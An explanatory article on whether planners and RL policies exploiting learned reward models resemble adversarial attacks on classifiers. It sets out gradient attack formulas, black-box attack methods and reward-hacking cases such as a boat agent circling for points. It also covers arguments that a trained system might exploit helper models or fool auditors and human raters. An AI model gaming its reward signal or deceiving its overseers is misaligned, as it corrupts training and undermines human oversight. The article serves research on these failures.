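# Adversarial examples and exploited value models: where the analogy holds and where it breaks

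## Adversarial examples, learned evaluators and planners

An adversarial example is an input deliberately constructed to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output. The usual illustration is a photograph with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. An image classifier (a model that assigns pictures to categories) gives the altered photograph a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers have studied such inputs intensively since 2013, both as a puzzle about neural networks and as a security problem.

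AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, has a problem that resembles adversarial examples. Many systems use a learned score to help choose what to do. A planner, for example, searches through possible actions for the one that scores highest. The score is an estimate, so the search may find an action that scores too high and turns out badly. Many writers on alignment consider this the same phenomenon, with the planner in the attacker's place. Others reply that a planner is not an attacker and that the comparison is misleading.

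### The panda and the gibbon

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. A classifier called GoogLeNet labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the pattern alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern was not a hidden picture of a gibbon. The change was so small that rounding the altered picture to the 8 bits of an ordinary image file erases it completely, as Goodfellow explains in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*.

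To find such a pattern, an attacker turns training around. Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label, $\theta$ for the classifier's weights and $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct label less probability. Training adjusts $\theta$ to bring the loss down. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and adjusts the image to drive the loss up. In the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker solves

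$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The most common choice of $S$ allows every pixel value to move by at most some small $\varepsilon$. If $\delta$ is the change that solves this problem, $x + \delta$ is the adversarial example.

For a neural network nobody can solve the problem exactly, so attackers approximate. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step:

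$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

This method works out whether raising each pixel's value would raise or lower the loss, then moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. For the panda, $\varepsilon$ was 0.007. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back inside $S$ after each one.

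It may seem odd that changes this small matter at all. The explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues offer is mostly arithmetic. Take a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, an attacker who moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input numbers. If $m$ is 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.007, the total moves by 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move it by about 0.03. Neural networks, they argue, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. (A rival explanation is that classifiers rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but stop doing so under small deliberate changes.)

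### What the attacker knows and may do

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows and which inputs the attacker may use. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attacker as one with little or none, who may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. The panda attack is white-box because computing the gradient it uses requires the network's weights.

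An attacker can fool a classifier without access to its gradients. Recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to do so, according to NIST. An attacker can also train a substitute model, find adversarial examples that fool it, and use them on the real target, because adversarial examples made for one model often work on others with different architectures and training data.

Which inputs count as adversarial examples depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) lists five possible rules. The attacker may be limited to changes that no human can detect, or to changes that preserve the content. Under looser rules, the attacker may start from scratch and produce anything that looks like a real input, anything that carries some required content, or any input at all. Illegal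 streams of pay-per-view boxing matches are an example of content-preserving changes. The streamer can crop the picture or re-film it off a television screen. The result is obviously altered, but viewers don't mind as long as they can follow the fight and the copyright filter misses it.

An adversarial example therefore need not involve a small change. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers a definition that omits size and requires only that an attacker "intentionally designed" the input to cause a mistake. He treats the bound $\varepsilon$ as a way to label altered images. Nobody has labelled the altered panda, but if the change is small enough the right answer must still be "panda", so a program can count the classifier's mistakes without a human looking at every picture. He calls this setup a toy game, useful for basic research but remote from most practical security.

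### Evaluators

An evaluator is any learned function that scores outcomes, plans or texts. A value function estimates the total reward a system will collect from a given situation onwards, such as the chance of winning from a position in a board game. A reward model gives outputs scores meant to predict which of two a person would prefer. A verifier estimates the probability that a proposed solution is correct.

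Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built a reward model for summaries of Reddit posts. They showed people pairs of summaries, asked which was better, and trained the model so that the gap between two scores gives the log odds that a person prefers the higher-scoring summary. A gap of 1 means a person has about a 73% chance of preferring it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a verifier on school arithmetic. They had a language model attempt each training problem 100 times and marked every attempt by its final answer alone.

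The three types overlap. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier gives a score after every token (a word or piece of a word), so it is also a value function. Stiennon and colleagues initialized a separate value function with a copy of their reward model.

What all of them share is a gap between the score and the thing it is meant to measure. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write it as

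$$U = V + X$$

where $U$ is the evaluator's score, $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. The equation cannot be false, since $X$ is just $U$ minus $V$. Everything of interest lies in what one assumes about $X$: whether it is independent of $V$, say, or how often it takes extreme values. In the arithmetic case one source of error is easy to see. Some attempts reach the right number by bad reasoning, the training data marks them correct, and a verifier that learns to score such attempts highly has a positive $X$ on them.

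Even an exact check can measure something other than $V$, which is what the designers wanted. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) defines a verifier as a function that returns 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. Such a function can be ordinary code with nothing learned in it. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learned to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The reward included partial credit for programs that built without passing verification. This reward rose steeply, but the paper cautions that the curve does not by itself establish better verification ability.

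Measuring $X$ requires some access to $V$, which usually means expensive human judgement. To avoid this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used its preferences to train "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized against the proxies. The gold score serves as $V$ and the proxy score as $U$.

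### Planners and other optimizers

A planner looks for the plan $a$ that solves

$$\max_{a \in A} U(a) = \max_{a \in A} \, [V(a) + X(a)]$$

where $A$ is the feasible set, the plans it can actually carry out. A plan can win because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and the planner sees only the sum. (Two names for what may follow are regressional Goodhart, where selecting on a noisy score also selects for noise, and extremal Goodhart, where the relation between score and true value changes at extreme scores.)

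The planner and the attacker both hold a trained function fixed and search its inputs for a maximum, but they maximize different things. The attacker maximizes the classifier's error, because the loss in the panda formula compares the classifier's output with the correct label. The planner maximizes a score in which the evaluator's error is one component.

Planning here means searching at decision time, which requires no change to the system's weights. The system generates candidate plans, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes and carries out the plan with the highest score. Game-playing programs that look ahead through possible moves work this way.

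Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy, the model that produces the actions or texts. Stiennon and colleagues repeatedly had their policy write summaries, scored them with the reward model, and adjusted the policy's weights to make high-scoring summaries more likely. After training, the policy can run without the evaluator, but its weights retain whatever it learned from the evaluator's errors.

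The simplest method, best-of-$n$ sampling, draws $n$ outputs from the policy and keeps the one with the highest evaluator score. Cobbe and colleagues used $n = 100$ for most of their tests.

Best-of-$n$ and the usual reinforcement-learning algorithms need only the evaluator's scores, which is black-box access in threat-model terms. A planner that has the evaluator's weights can also follow gradients, as the panda attack did.

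### KL divergence and the KL penalty

Designers who train a policy against a reward model usually restrain it, and the usual restraint is a penalty on KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). This is a measure of how far the optimized policy $\pi$ has moved from the policy $\pi_0$ it started from:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_{x} \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The divergence compares how likely an output is under the new policy with how likely it was under the starting policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities, averaged over outputs sampled from the new policy. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the new policy always gives one answer, which the old policy gave one time in a thousand, the divergence is $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

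For best-of-$n$ sampling, the formula for KL divergence from the base policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This gives 0.19 nats for $n = 2$, 3.6 for $n = 100$, and about 6 for $n = 1{,}000$. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples.

With the penalty in place, training no longer maximizes the score alone. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. If $\beta$ is 0.1, an output that has become a thousand times likelier must score about 0.7 points more to pay for itself. The policy that solves this exactly multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{U/\beta}$ and rescales, so a small $\beta$ approaches plain maximization over whatever the starting policy could produce, and a large one leaves that policy almost as it was.

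The main reason for the penalty is that a reward model has learned from a limited range of texts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper to give this reason, describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. Stiennon and colleagues give the same reason and add that the penalty also deters the policy from collapsing into a single kind of answer.

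KL divergence is also a rough measure of how much optimization has taken place, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses it that way. But it is a poor measure for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increases KL far more than best-of-$n$ does for a similar amount of optimization, and they point out that a policy can drift in ways that don't affect the reward.

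A planner's KL penalty resembles $\varepsilon$ in that both keep an optimizer near a starting point, but KL divergence is an average, while $\varepsilon$ caps the change to every input. Suppose a policy behaves exactly as before 99% of the time, and in the remaining 1% gives an answer that the starting policy would have given once in a billion tries. Its divergence from the starting policy is about 0.15 nats, less than that of picking the better of two samples.

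### Side by side

Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues treat overoptimization as an instance of the same law. Overoptimization means pushing an evaluator's score past the point where true value starts to fall. Whether the two also share a mechanism is disputed. The table shows the typical case of each.

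| | Adversarial example | Optimized evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Who optimizes | An attacker, who wants a wrong output | A planner, a training algorithm or a sampling procedure, which the designers set running to get good results |
| What varies | One input; the model stays fixed | The plan, the sampled output or the policy's weights; the evaluator usually stays fixed |
| What limits the variation | The threat model: a cap of $\varepsilon$ on each pixel, or a looser rule such as keeping the content intact | The feasible set, the amount of search or sampling, and the KL penalty if there is one |
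| What counts as an error | A label that differs from the correct one | A score above the true value of the chosen plan (an underrated plan costs only the chance to use it) |
| Who bears the harm | Whoever relies on the classifier, while the attacker gains | Whoever wanted the true value, often including the people who ran the optimizer |

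## The view that a planner is an adversarial attacker

The case for treating a planner as an attacker is short. As a list of premises, it goes like this:

1. The evaluator makes errors. For some plans, the score $U$ differs from the true value $V$.
2. Some of these errors are large and upward. A few bad plans, which the planner could actually carry out, score higher than any good plan.
3. The planner selects for high scores and sees nothing else. It cannot tell a plan that scores high because it is good from one that scores high because the evaluator overrates it.
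4. So the more plans the planner searches, the likelier it is to settle on a bad plan that the evaluator overrates.

This list does not include intent, so on this view, anything that searches for inputs that make a model produce a particular output is doing what an attacker does.

### Which premise carries the weight

Premise 3 is close to true by definition, and premise 1 is very hard to deny. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that almost no proxy qualifies when the optimizer may choose any policy, including randomized ones, because the two rewards must either rank all policies identically or include one that is constant. Expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how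 often the policy takes that action there, so it is linear in those frequencies. If two linear functions rank policies differently and neither is constant, some change in the frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

But the fall may be tiny. Let $a_U$ be the plan with the highest score and $a_V$ the plan with the highest true value. The planner chose $a_U$, so $U(a_U) \ge U(a_V)$. Writing each score as true value plus error and rearranging gives

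$$V(a_V) - V(a_U) \le X(a_U) - X(a_V)$$

The left side is the value the planner loses by relying on the evaluator. If no error in the feasible set exceeds 0.1 in either direction, the loss is at most 0.2, however hard the planner searches. An evaluator that is slightly wrong everywhere therefore does fairly little harm.

That leaves premise 2 to carry the weight. The main evidence for it is the record of neural networks under attack, where errors like the panda's are both large and confident. The evidence that an evaluator works well usually comes from ordinary examples, which hardly bear on premise 2 at all. Suppose one plan in a million is a bad plan with a score above every good one. A test on 10,000 random plans will miss all such plans 99% of the time. Picking the best of 100 random plans will almost never go wrong either, since the chance of drawing a bad one is 0.01%. With a million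 draws the chance is 63%, and with ten million it is near certainty. The evaluator is the same throughout. (Real planners don't draw at random. A search that follows rising scores may reach the bad plans much sooner, or never.)

Security research on the order of play makes the planner look more like an attacker than it might at first. Goodfellow observes that when the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins, but when the defender moves first and the attacker can adapt, defence is extremely difficult. An evaluator with fixed weights is in the position of a defender that has moved first, because the planner adapts to it.

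The attacker in the panda example maximizes error, which a planner does not do, but many attackers need a specific error. In Goodfellow's example, an intruder who wants to get past a face-recognition system has to be recognized as a particular person with access to the building, and any other mistake would not get them in. A planner also pushes for one specific output, a high score, but unlike the intruder, it can get that output without causing an error, by finding a good plan.

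### The universal engineering machine

An early version of the idea was about engineering design, not AI misbehaving. In *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, a guest lecture at Berkeley, Goodfellow (2016) described a "universal engineering machine". Engineers would train a network to predict how well a design performs, then search for the input with the best predicted performance and build it. The general name for this is model-based optimization. He concluded in his slides that inputs from outside the training domain are a bottleneck for the whole approach. No attacker is involved, since the engineers run the search on their own model, and they stand to lose a useful invention. In 2018, Goodfellow still listed model-based optimization among the possible applications of research on adversarial examples.

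A research field has since grown up around the problem. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) assembled *Design-Bench*, a set of test tasks for what they call offline model-based optimization, in which the designer has past measurements but cannot make new ones. One task starts from 21,263 superconductors with known critical temperatures (the temperature below which a material conducts without resistance). Each design is a list of 86 numbers giving the mixture of elements, and the aim is to find a mixture with a higher critical temperature.

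The naive method trains a network $\hat f$ on the measurements, starts from a known design $x_0$ and climbs:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \nabla_x \hat f(x_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Apart from the projection back into the allowed set, this is nearly the multi-step attack on image classifiers, with predicted performance in place of the loss. According to Trabucco and colleagues, it generally fails, because it produces designs that "fool" the network into predicting a high value, "analogously to adversarial examples".

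Other researchers in the field call these inputs adversarial without the qualifier "analogously". *RoMA* (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) identifies the main challenge as avoiding "adversarially optimized inputs", meaning inputs whose performance the network greatly overestimates. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) goes further and builds the equivalence into its method. It generates adversarial examples during training with a set number of gradient steps, then uses the same number to search for designs, in order to keep the search inside the region where training has made the network's predictions cautious. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) still gives a similar diagnosis. It says the key difficulty is that the data may barely cover the best designs, and that optimizing a learned model can drive the search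 to places where the model is unreliable.

This is good evidence for the four premises, because it comes from people who simply want better materials and molecules and have no stake in arguments about AI risk. It also limits what the premises can prove. Trabucco and colleagues point out that a designer who stays very close to the data will rarely beat the best design already in it. They give a toy case with the objective $f(x, y) = -x^2 - y^2$. The data may include designs with a good $x$ and others with a good $y$ but none with both. A search that combines the two lands outside the data and is right to do so. On many of their tasks, existing methods do find designs better than any in the data. So harder search can turn up more error and more value at once, and premise 4 is silent on the proportions. (For superconductors even the improvement is a little uncertain, since nobody made the new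 materials. A second learned model, trained on more data, supplied the "true" temperatures.)

### From designs to agents

The idea entered the AI safety literature in 2016, the same year as Goodfellow's lecture, with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda-setting paper that Dario Amodei co-wrote. Its section on reward hacking, where a system earns high reward in ways its designers did not intend, says that "in some sense" the problem is that a machine-learning system "has an adversarial relationship with its reward function". The system may be very capable and can keep trying new exploits, while the reward function stays the same. This argument applies Goodfellow's point about who moves first to rewards.

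The paper connects this to adversarial examples, but only as one case among several. Sophisticated rewards have to refer to abstract concepts, which designers will probably need neural networks to learn, and neural networks have adversarial counterexamples. A learned reward over many dimensions could be hackable if it takes "pathologically high values" along just one of them. But in the paper's best-known example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess closes its eyes, which can happen without a fault in any neural network. The paper therefore warns that resistance to adversarial counterexamples can address only some reward hacking.

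OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Amodei, has a similar split. Most of it concerns CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. An agent trained on the score found a lagoon where it could keep circling and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players. This case, which writers on AI safety often cite, isn't an adversarial example in the sense at issue here, because the score came from ordinary game code that awarded points exactly as written.

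Near the end, Clark and Amodei suggest that a system might learn a common-sense reward from many similar games and extrapolate it to a new one. They warn that if neural networks do the extrapolating, adversarial examples in those networks could create "unnatural" regions of high reward that don't correspond to any reasonable real-world goal. This is almost exactly premise 2, but they raise it only as a possibility and don't test it experimentally.

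Two years later *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents on learned rewards, listed adversarial inputs as one potential source of reward gaming. It added that an agent usually can't feed the reward model any input it likes and has to bring the input about through its actions, a qualification that most statements of the argument leave out. Even so, it described the question of whether better reward models can overcome reward gaming in practice as "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

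### A planning system in parts

Alignment researchers also make the argument about a particular kind of architecture, where the source of the "attack" is easiest to see. The agent has four parts. An action network proposes promising actions, a world model predicts the situation each action would lead to, and a value network scores that situation. A tree search uses all three to explore sequences of actions, mostly along the branches that look best.

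The other three parts together generate candidate inputs for the value network, check its outputs and generate more inputs like the ones that scored highest. Short of using the value network's gradients, an attacker could hardly design a better procedure. In many such systems the action network also learns from the results of the search and comes to propose the kinds of action the search has favoured. If the search favours an action because of an error in the value network, later searches will start from that action.

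With 30 possible actions at each step, there are about 24 million sequences five steps long. If the value network badly overrates one predicted situation in a million, the tree contains about 24 overrated situations. The search examines only a small part of the tree, but it chooses that part by score. A sequence can also score well because the world model wrongly predicts that it leads to a very good situation.

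Some writers conclude from this that no evaluator would withstand a sufficiently strong search, so they regard any design in which an agent looks for the plans an evaluator rates highest as doomed. That conclusion needs a stronger version of premise 2. Every evaluator anyone could train would have to give top scores to some bad plans, and the search would have to be able to reach those plans.

### Main systems and helpers

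*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the most systematic version of this view. It divides an alignment scheme into a main system, which acts in the world, and helper systems, such as reward models, which train or check the main system. It argues that helpers are exploitable by default and that most alignment schemes fail if the main system exploits one. At the time, FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Its own researchers had beaten a superhuman Go program with an adversarial policy.

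The danger this creates depends on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. Its ability grows with its computing power and with its knowledge of the helper, which can range from rough familiarity to full access to the weights. FAR.AI rated five families of alignment proposals on both ability and incentive, and describes the ratings as subjective.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
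|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning, in which the system copies demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model answers hard questions by putting sub-questions to copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
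| Auditing tools, which test or inspect the system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The top two rows rate high because the helper supplies the training signal, so training rewards the main system for exploiting it. People can correct a reward model when they notice errors, but the main system may find new exploits faster than people can fix them, or learn to trick the people. Scalable oversight is meant to prevent such trickery, and FAR.AI worries about outputs that fool the human and the AI assistant together.

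Imitation learning rates lower because the system gains nothing from a high score. It only has to match the demonstrations, and the closest it comes to reward hacking is memorizing them too closely. However, its performance is limited to around human level. In amplification, a model consults copies of itself, so it has a high ability to exploit their weaknesses. But it has little incentive to do so, because it does better by avoiding questions that would make them fail. If a copy does get a sub-question wrong, the error can spread through all the reasoning built on that answer.

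For auditing tools, the pressure is mostly indirect. Developers who abandon training runs when the audit looks bad and keep those where it looks good are selecting for systems that pass. A system that knows about the audit and has long-term goals of its own might also try to fool it. The incentive column groups these two adversaries together, although the first is a selection process with no goals and the second is the trained system itself. FAR.AI acknowledges the first kind when it says that the "adversary" may in practice be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights). The four premises need only the first kind. An argument about a system that schemes against its auditors needs further premises about what the system knows and wants.

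FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterward, and a 35% chance that they never would. It set a low bar for "solved", which meant only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Given those odds, FAR.AI prefers to look for alignment methods that still work when the helper systems are vulnerable.

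Researchers who train language models still describe their work in these terms. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) write that in reinforcement learning from human feedback the policy "can be viewed as an adversary" that exploits the reward model's limited robustness during training. They test whether training the reward model against deliberate attacks reduces reward hacking. They treat reward models and search-engine rankers as the same kind of target, since both score text and both fail when a worse text outscores a better one. But in the attacks that edit text to fool a reward model, the attacker starts from a response that people have rejected and tries to raise its score. A policy in training doesn't start from a rejected response, and it can raise its score by writing a better one.

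## The view that the comparison misleads

Sceptics of the comparison think it matters a great deal that an optimizer, unlike an attacker, can succeed without causing an error. They accept that learned evaluators make mistakes and that optimization can find some of them, but they doubt that research on adversarial examples helps much in predicting how often this will happen or how much harm it will do.

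### An intuition pump

By the late 2010s the comparison was common among alignment researchers. In *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, Mind (2017) wrote of the case where an AI manipulates the state of the world to maximize a neural network's estimate of value: "That's just the standard problem of adversarial examples."

In *The Goodhart Game*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, John_Maxwell (2019) called the analogy no more than "an intuition pump", a picture that makes a conclusion feel right without proving it. He argues that a system optimizing a flawed measure picks an input to maximize something, and may or may not handle that input badly, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for inputs that a model handles badly. In his view, the two cases share only that models do poorly on some inputs, which is ordinary classification error. He allows that attackers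 and optimizers may both push a model away from the inputs it handles well, but he considers this distribution shift, a mismatch between the inputs a model trained on and those it later meets, which researchers already knew about.

He supports this with a small calculation. Suppose one model is right 99% of the time and a second is right 99.9% of the time, and their errors are uncorrelated. An attacker runs inputs through both and waits for them to disagree. With two possible labels, this can happen in two ways:

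- The first model is wrong and the second is right: $0.01 \times 0.999 = 0.00999$
- The first model is right and the second is wrong: $0.99 \times 0.001 = 0.00099$

The models disagree on about 1.1% of inputs, and the first is wrong in $0.00999 / 0.01098$ of those cases, or about 10 times in 11. The attacker can therefore expect a disagreement after about 91 inputs, and it will probably be an error by the first model. The attacker needs no gradients or correct labels. Maxwell concludes that any model with any error at all is vulnerable in theory, and that solving adversarial examples is essentially the same as getting 100% accuracy on every problem. He considers this a poor target for alignment research because reaching it would look a bit like solving general intelligence.

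The result would change little if the two models' errors were correlated. If every error of the second model were also an error of the first, the first would be wrong whenever they disagreed, though the attacker would miss the tenth of its errors that the two share. The result does depend on where the inputs come from, because both accuracy figures describe an ordinary mix of inputs. An attacker who searches among unusual inputs can't rely on either figure.

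The commenter Gurkenglas objected that the argument "proves too much". The counterexample is a cat detector that is perfect except that it also labels close-ups of the sun as cats. A perfect detector would correctly disagree with it about the sun. But Gurkenglas held that a close-up of the sun is not an adversarial example, because it is far from any image an attacker is likely to start from. John_Maxwell replied that it is one by his definition, which is as broad as Goodfellow's.

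The objection is stronger than this reply suggests. The panda was surprising because the error lay so close to a photograph that the classifier got right. Accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't predict that, since one classifier with 99% accuracy might have an error close to nearly every photograph and another close to almost none. The broad definition, which counts any error that someone can find by searching as an adversarial example, avoids this problem but also strengthens the case for the comparison. Under that definition, a planner's overrated plan differs from an adversarial example only in that nobody intended the error, and the argument for the comparison never relied on intent.

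A planner can pick up a lot of error without aiming for it. Suppose a plan's score is the sum of its true value $V$ and an error $X$, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Out of 100 plans, someone who picks the one with the largest error gets an average error of 2.5 and an average true value of 0. A planner that picks the one with the highest score gets an average error of 1.8, about 70% as much, but it also gets an average true value of 1.8, which is much better than a random plan's average of 0. The large error supports the comparison and the high true value counts against it, though other distributions would give different results.

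### Two options, one of them a trap

Maxwell proposes a contest that he thinks would test the alignment problem more directly. A program receives labelled data from a function that represents what the program's operators want, and has to name the input where the function is highest. Its penalty is the gap between the function's maximum and the function's value at the chosen input.

He then makes the contest harder. Most inputs have negative values, just as most random actions by a powerful AI would be bad, and the program can abstain for a score of zero. Some of the labels are noise. The program may also have to choose from a feasible set that contains little or no labelled data, as an agent must when it faces new circumstances. The goal is to keep the chance of proposing a negative-value input well below 0.1%. Organizers could produce many problems by changing the feasible set and use them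 to compare methods such as quantilization, which picks at random from the top-scoring options instead of taking the best one.

In this contest, the classic adversarial example is an odd special case in which the feasible set has only two points, both chosen by someone who has inspected the program's model. Maxwell writes that the universe is "rarely perverse enough" to do this. He suspects that having more options makes Goodhart's law easier to overcome, because a program can fall back on the labelled input with the best known result. But he admits that a real agent often couldn't, since the best behaviour in its data may have suited only the circumstances of the time.

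One problem with this argument is that a large search can favor overrated plans even without an adversary. A planner that scores ten million plans is in effect choosing among the few with the highest scores, and a plan whose score is much too high is more likely than most to be one of them.

Maxwell also gives an example of a function that would be perverse in the relevant sense, a parabola with a single bad point exactly at its peak. A program that fits a parabola to the data and guesses the peak will land on the bad point. He considers this unlikely in practice, unless functions tend to behave differently near their true maximum. But extremal Goodhart is close to the claim that scores do behave differently there, so this part of the disagreement is a question of fact.

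A similar contest, Design-Bench, which Trabucco and colleagues published three years later, provides some evidence on this. It also gives a program fixed measurements and judges the input it picks. The researchers warned that simply climbing the learned function can lead to inputs that fool it, as adversarial examples do. But in their tests this naive method was surprisingly competitive with more sophisticated ones, and on several tasks it found a better design than any in the data. So the researchers drew the analogy again in much the kind of test that Maxwell wanted to replace it with, but the naive method did better than the analogy would suggest.

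### Attacks that threaten nobody

Maxwell calls adversarial examples "undermotivated", and Gilmer and colleagues make the same complaint. They cite 70 papers that treat resistance to small or otherwise restricted changes as a gain in security, and argue that the rules in this literature don't match any real security concern. Real attackers, such as the boxing streamers, often don't need to hide their changes.

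It takes some work to construct even a plausible case where an attacker needs to hide the changes. Suppose an attacker wants a home voice assistant to unlock a security system, and conceals the command in what sounds like an ordinary voicemail. The disguise matters only if someone who might become suspicious is there to hear the message, and if the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud, which would reveal the attack anyway. The paper points out that if an attacker has an easier way to succeed without causing a labelling error, research on labelling errors may miss something important about the system's security.

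The paper's definition of an adversarial example also counts against the comparison, at least in wording. It requires that an adversary supplied the example, "not that the example itself is somehow special". No adversary supplies a planner's plans, so a bad plan with a high score isn't an adversarial example under this definition. This settles how to use the term, but an overrated plan does the same damage whatever it is called.

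Gilmer and colleagues criticize papers that claim to improve security, and exempt work with other motives. They don't discuss planners, but their point about rules matters for the comparison. A planner doesn't start from somebody else's photograph or need to keep its changes small. The closest of the paper's five rules is the least restrictive, which lets the attacker use any input at all. But a planner has to produce its inputs by acting in the world, which no pixel attack has to do. Because a planner has a wider choice of inputs than the usual attacker but is more limited in how it can produce them, a failure rate measured with a cap of $\varepsilon$ on each pixel could be either too high or too low for a planner.

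In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini accepts that the standard demonstrations are harmless. He says that a picture of a cat that a model labels as guacamole with 99% confidence is "not a real threat". He thinks it still matters because it points to something fundamental about machine-learning models, which is how easily people can make them perform arbitrarily badly in important settings. Gilmer and colleagues give a similar reason for studying the subject, which is that learned functions can fail in ways that don't resemble human or software failures, and their error on held-out data may not reveal this. Their criticism therefore gives no reason to doubt that large hidden errors exist, and little evidence of how often a system would run into them without an attacker.

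### Whether an agent looks for flaws in its own values

In the cases so far, the evaluator has been separate from whatever searches for high scores. *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* argues that an agent's own values work differently. An agent that likes candy uses its planning to get candy. It doesn't search for the plan that would most strongly trigger its liking for candy, so the liking can be imperfect without causing disaster. In the essay's words, "Values steer optimization; they are not optimized against." An agent that can think about its own thinking would even try to avoid inputs that exploit its values, much as someone trying to quit gambling stays out of casinos.

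Critics reply that an agent can avoid only the flaws it recognizes. An option its designers would call an exploit may look to the agent like a clever new idea, and new environments keep presenting such options that its training never covered. A commenter in the thread *Values steer optimization; they are not optimized against* adds that an agent could notice something in itself that pushes it to work hard, study that influence, write down "working hard" as one of its values and then maximize it. The first reply is harder to answer because it applies even if the agent never looks for flaws. An agent choosing between two options will take the one its values overrate if that one looks better. But agents that don't search for whatever their values rate highest should come across far fewer overrated options, and the number of options they consider matters a great deal when overrated ones are rare.

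### A little optimization at a time

A commenter on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the FAR.AI essay on exploitable helpers, raised a more practical objection. The commenter accepted that a strong enough search would break any particular reward model, but argued that training never requires a search that strong against any particular one.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers can keep collecting ratings while they train. If the policy finds an exploit, raters see it in the outputs and mark it down. The reward model learns from these ratings, and the policy then trains against the corrected model. The reward model therefore needs to be accurate only about outputs the current policy is likely to produce, and only until the next batch of ratings arrives.

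The earlier bound on a planner's loss makes this more precise. Let $A_t$ be the set of outputs that the policy can reach in round $t$, before the next ratings come in. If no error inside $A_t$ exceeds $e_t$ in either direction, then relying on the reward model loses at most $2e_t$ in value compared with the best output in $A_t$. Errors outside $A_t$ don't affect this bound, however large they are. A KL penalty helps keep $A_t$ small.

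On this view, the main problem with a reward model that has many exploits is the expense of collecting more human ratings to get the same improvement. The commenter expects companies to keep reducing this cost for commercial reasons, and believes that larger models already need fewer ratings. The commenter argues that the same reasoning applies to scalable oversight.

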